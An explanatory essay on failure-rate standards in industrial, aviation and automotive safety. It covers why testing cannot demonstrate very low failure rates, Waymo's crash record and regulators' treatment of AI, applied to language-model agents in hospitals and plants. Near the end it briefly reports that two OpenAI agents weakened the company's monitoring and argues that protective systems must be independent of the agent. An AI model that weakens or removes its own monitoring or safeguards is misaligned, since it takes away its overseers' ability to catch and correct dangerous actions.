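If Nolla's system makes a serious mistake with one acne patient in 1,000, Utah's reviewers will probably not find out during the pilot. In a chemical plant or an aircraft, dangerous failures must be thousands or millions of times rarer than that, and engineers must convince a regulator of this before the system goes into use.

### The permitted failure rates

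IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest, and each sets a limit on failures that depends on how often the system has to act. For an emergency shutdown, which a plant may need only once in several years, engineers estimate the chance that it fails when needed. For a controller that works all the time, such as one that keeps a reactor's temperature steady, they estimate dangerous failures per hour.

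| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (needed more often) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

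In aviation, the acceptable rate of a failure depends on its worst effect. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, limits failures that significantly reduce safety margins to about one in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about one in 10 million hours for failures that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and about one in a billion hours for catastrophic failures, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

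This last limit applies separately to each kind of catastrophic failure, and it is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, with very narrow exceptions. It treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Three copies of one language model that vote on each action would probably count as one component under this rule, because they make the same mistakes.

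Current agents fail far more often than such rates allow. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours and a constant hazard rate would have a 1.7% chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work, about 1,700 times the hourly limit for SIL 1. Most of these failures would do no harm, but to meet that limit the developer would have to show that fewer than one in 1,700 was dangerous.

### How much testing it would take

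Suppose a hospital tests an agent on $n$ independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. A hospital that makes twenty schedule changes a week would need nearly three years without a bad change to show that the rate is probably below 0.1%. If one change were bad, it would need about four and a half years.

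The cases must also resemble real work, and repeating the same case adds little evidence. If a model mostly repeats its errors, as GPT-6.2 Astra does on easy questions, 1,000 attempts spread over 100 cases provide an amount of evidence closer to that of 100 independent trials than 1,000.

| Limit | Hours without failure | Time with one system running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years |
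| 1 in 10 million hours (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours (aviation) | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Limits on failures per demand are easier to test. Demonstrating SIL 1 takes about 30 demands without a failure, and SIL 4 about 30,000, provided engineers can simulate the emergencies realistically.

Engineers have known for decades that very low failure rates take too long to measure by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

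They also asked whether testers could extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolating the falling error rates of AI models has the same weakness, because even if the trend continues, confirming that the rate has reached one in a billion takes as long as testing from scratch.

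Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the viewpoint of an observer with no prior knowledge of the system. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the observer should estimate the chance of another $t$ clean hours as

$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If an observer has no other reason to trust it, an agent that has run a stockroom for a year without a serious error has a 50% chance of another clean year and a 9% chance of ten more. An observer with good reasons to trust the design can justify more confidence, but most of that confidence then comes from those reasons rather than the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by a researcher who has worked on the same problem for cars, reports that the confidence justified after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence justified beforehand.

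Faster testing can help when a system makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could meet the same flight requirement in 16 days for a system that makes one decision a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. A language-model agent that needed ten minutes per decision would take about 260 years to run the same tests, but 10,000 copies running in parallel would finish in under two weeks. Computing time is therefore no longer the main obstacle for systems that make decisions this rarely.

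The obstacle to relying on very large simulated tests is judging the answers. In their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that cheap computers have made such tests feasible, but point out that the test software and whatever decides which answers are right then become the sources of doubt. If a hospital's simulator has no rule against double-booking the surgical scope, an agent that double-books it can still pass millions of tests.

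### Why certification relies on development evidence

The FAA accepts that exhaustively testing a complex system may be impossible or impractical. Manufacturers may instead use development assurance, which is planned, documented work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The more severe the effects of a failure, the more rigorous this work has to be.

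DO-178C is the usual rulebook for aircraft software. It offers no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data because the available methods did not give trustworthy results, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Instead, DO-178C assigns software a level from A to E based on the worst effect of a failure. At level A, developers must link every requirement to its code and tests, and show that the tests exercise every condition in the code that can change a decision. For example, if a program books a surgical scope only when the scope is free and sterile, the tests must show that failing either condition alone blocks the booking.

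ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. At the strictest grade, random hardware failures must stay below about 10 per billion hours. The standard sets no such limit for software, because software doesn't wear out. As Butler and Finelli explain, its faults are there from the start, and it fails when an input triggers one.

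Littlewood and Strigini have long criticised this approach. In their 2011 follow-up, they argue that good practice doesn't guarantee extreme reliability, and they found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what failure rate a developer could claim after following it. Even if a development method has met its target in all ten of its previous projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will do so again is only 11 in 12, by a formula in the 1993 paper. They accept that some complex software has been extremely dependable, such as telephone switches that were down for less than three minutes a year, but engineers knew this only after years of operation.

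A language model fits these methods poorly. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters, none of which corresponds to a requirement such as "never book the scope twice". Testers also learn little from checking which code their tests have run, because the software does nearly the same arithmetic for every input. Much of the model's behaviour comes from its training data, so the developer would have to show that the data cover the conditions of use. Language models also give varying outputs, whereas the FAA requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

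Engineers of physical structures can often test at the extremes, because a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 90. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because a specific combination of ordinary inputs can make it fail. Language models lack it too, as shown when they got isolated easy questions wrong but answered nearly identical ones correctly.

### What happens to the evidence after a change

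A correction to a program can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only apparent way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure. Replacing a language model changes far more than a typical correction does. If a supplier releases a new model every three months, a hospital with twenty schedule changes a week can test each version on about 260 of them. Even if the model handles all 260 without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.2%, and the hospital has to start counting again with the next model.

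A hospital could keep using one version of an AI system, if the supplier allows it. The evidence of the system's reliability would still lose value as the hospital bought new equipment, hired new staff and treated different patients. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies only to a particular environment, and that no method existed when they wrote for converting it to another. An agent's environment also includes its harness, which the hospital or supplier may change at any time.

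Regulators have started to take such changes into account. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, whose parameters stay fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers submit a change control plan with their original application, describing the intended updates, how they will test each one and what effect it could have. The manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application. This suits the planned retraining of a program that reads X-rays, but it would be hard to apply to an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model without telling the device maker what has changed.

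### Waymo's record

Self-driving taxis are the best example of a narrow AI system with a large amount of safety evidence from real use. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

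Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 185 crashes where 1,026 were expected, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently reached similar results. Companies have to report even trivial bumps involving self-driving cars, while people often don't report theirs. To make the two sets of crashes comparable, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a person to call the police, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes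 this serious in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The advantage varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

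The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely show that Waymo's cars were no worse than human drivers. At 25 miles per hour, 270 million miles take about 11 million hours. Driving that long without a catastrophic failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 3.6 million hours, still 280 times the aviation limit.

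Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective validation and uses a separate method to evaluate whether cars are ready for the road. It also introduces changes in stages. In July, for example, it was preparing to offer driverless service in four new cities, first to employees and then to the public, and was testing its software in a new type of car with a specialist on board. A language-model agent could be introduced in the same stages, but evidence about its reliability would accumulate more slowly. Every Waymo car does the same job, the worst failures are obvious, and researchers already know how often people fail at it. Hospital agents do many jobs under rules that differ between hospitals, and a bad schedule may never be recorded centrally.

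### Whether AI only has to beat people

If people do a job badly, requiring a machine to be nearly perfect before it replaces them may lead to more deaths. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, road crashes killed roughly 32,000 people a year in the United States. Littlewood and Strigini, who are otherwise very strict about evidence, accept that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the total risk, because the human activity it would replace fails quite often.

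This argument is strong for driving, where people do most of the work alone, often while tired or drunk. It is weaker in fields where engineers have already made systems much safer than an unaided person. At 25 miles per hour, there is about one death per 3.7 million hours of human driving. An aircraft component that caused catastrophic failures at that rate would exceed the limit more than 250 times over.

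A fair comparison also has to cover the whole process. A hospital coordinator makes mistakes, but nurses and surgeons notice some of them before patients come to harm. If an agent sends its schedules straight to the wards, all its errors should be compared with only those coordinator errors that colleagues miss.

An average failure rate also doesn't show how many failures happen at once. Suppose coordinators at 1,000 hospitals each make a serious error on one day in 100, independently of one another. About ten hospitals are then affected on a given day, and the number rarely exceeds 20. If all 1,000 instead use an agent that fails on one day in 1,000, the average falls to one hospital a day. But if a shared flaw causes the failures, all 1,000 hospitals are affected on the same day about once every three years, and no neighbouring hospital can take the patients.

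Waymo's cars had a milder failure of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation that their choice is safe. Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that they handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, but a surge in requests delayed Waymo's response to stalled cars. The stalled cars held up traffic, and Waymo paused its service that evening, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025). Asking for help had worked well on ordinary days, when few cars needed it at once.

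A shared design also has an advantage over human drivers, because one correction can reach every copy. Waymo announced a software update for its whole fleet within three days. But the correction comes after the copies have failed together, so it is of little use if that first failure would be catastrophic. Operators can limit the damage by introducing each new version at a few sites first and keeping a fallback that doesn't depend on the same model.

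### What authorities allow

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in adapting aviation methods to machine learning. Its 2024 guidance adds "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to the training data, the training process and the finished model. A developer must define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the data represent them. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. The FAA's roadmap also recommends a gradual approach, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm. Neither document includes a way to certify a general-purpose language model for flight control.

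The EU's AI Act covers many other fields. Its high-risk category includes AI in most medical devices and AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplies of water, gas and electricity. Such systems must be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose and perform consistently throughout their life. Their instructions must state how accurate they are. The Act names backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make them robust, and it also requires human oversight. It sets no maximum failure rate, so what it demands in practice will depend largely on technical standards that specify the details.

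Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, because the standards were not ready.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that run power plants, pipelines and factories. The agencies advise that AI such as language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. They also recommend keeping a person in the loop and designing each system so that critical operations continue if the AI fails. Operators can still use language models for other work, such as summarising maintenance records or suggesting why a pump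 has failed.

### Separating uses by the harm they can do

The amount of evidence needed depends on how severe a failure could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how long people would have to intervene. The same agent can therefore be safe for one hospital task and dangerous for another.

| Use | Worst likely harm | Reversible? | Time to intervene | Suitable evidence or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
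| Drafting next month's on-call roster for approval | Extra work, an unfilled shift | Yes | Days | A few hundred test cases and a program that checks the rules |
| Rearranging today's operations | A fatal delay | Partly | Minutes to hours | Thousands of real cases in shadow mode, plus checks on rooms, staff and equipment |
| Changing the dose on an infusion pump | Death | Often not | Minutes or less | Clinical trials and fixed dose limits that the model can't change |
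| Deciding when to shut down a chemical plant | Many deaths | No | Seconds | A conventional system built to the required SIL, with no language model in the decision |

Fixed limits outside the model can make a use acceptable even if the model alone could never meet the standard. Suppose an agent adjusts a plant's settings and sends a dangerous command about once a year. If a separate SIL 2 system blocks such commands and fails less than once in 100 demands, the plant should have less than one accident per century from this cause, or less than one per 1,000 years with a SIL 3 system. The engineers then only have to show that the agent sends dangerous commands rarely enough, which they can do with a few years of operation.

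This works only if the protective system is independent of the agent. An agent that can change the protective system could remove it, much as two of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring. Dangerous commands from the agent also have to be rare. If the agent sent one every day, the same SIL 2 system could let several through each year.

Fully autonomous weapons are an especially difficult case because they would choose and attack targets without a human decision. An attack on the wrong people cannot be undone, and nobody would have a chance to stop it. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the US military use Claude for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but argued that the best current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them.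 Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve the systems' reliability.

The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Officials said they had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but they also said a supplier should not decide how the military uses its products. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that designation in court.

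Amodei's argument about weapons mostly concerned whether the technology works well enough, while the government's reply mostly concerned who has the authority to decide. Pentagon policy requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it sets no maximum rate of wrongful attacks, and Amodei did not propose one.
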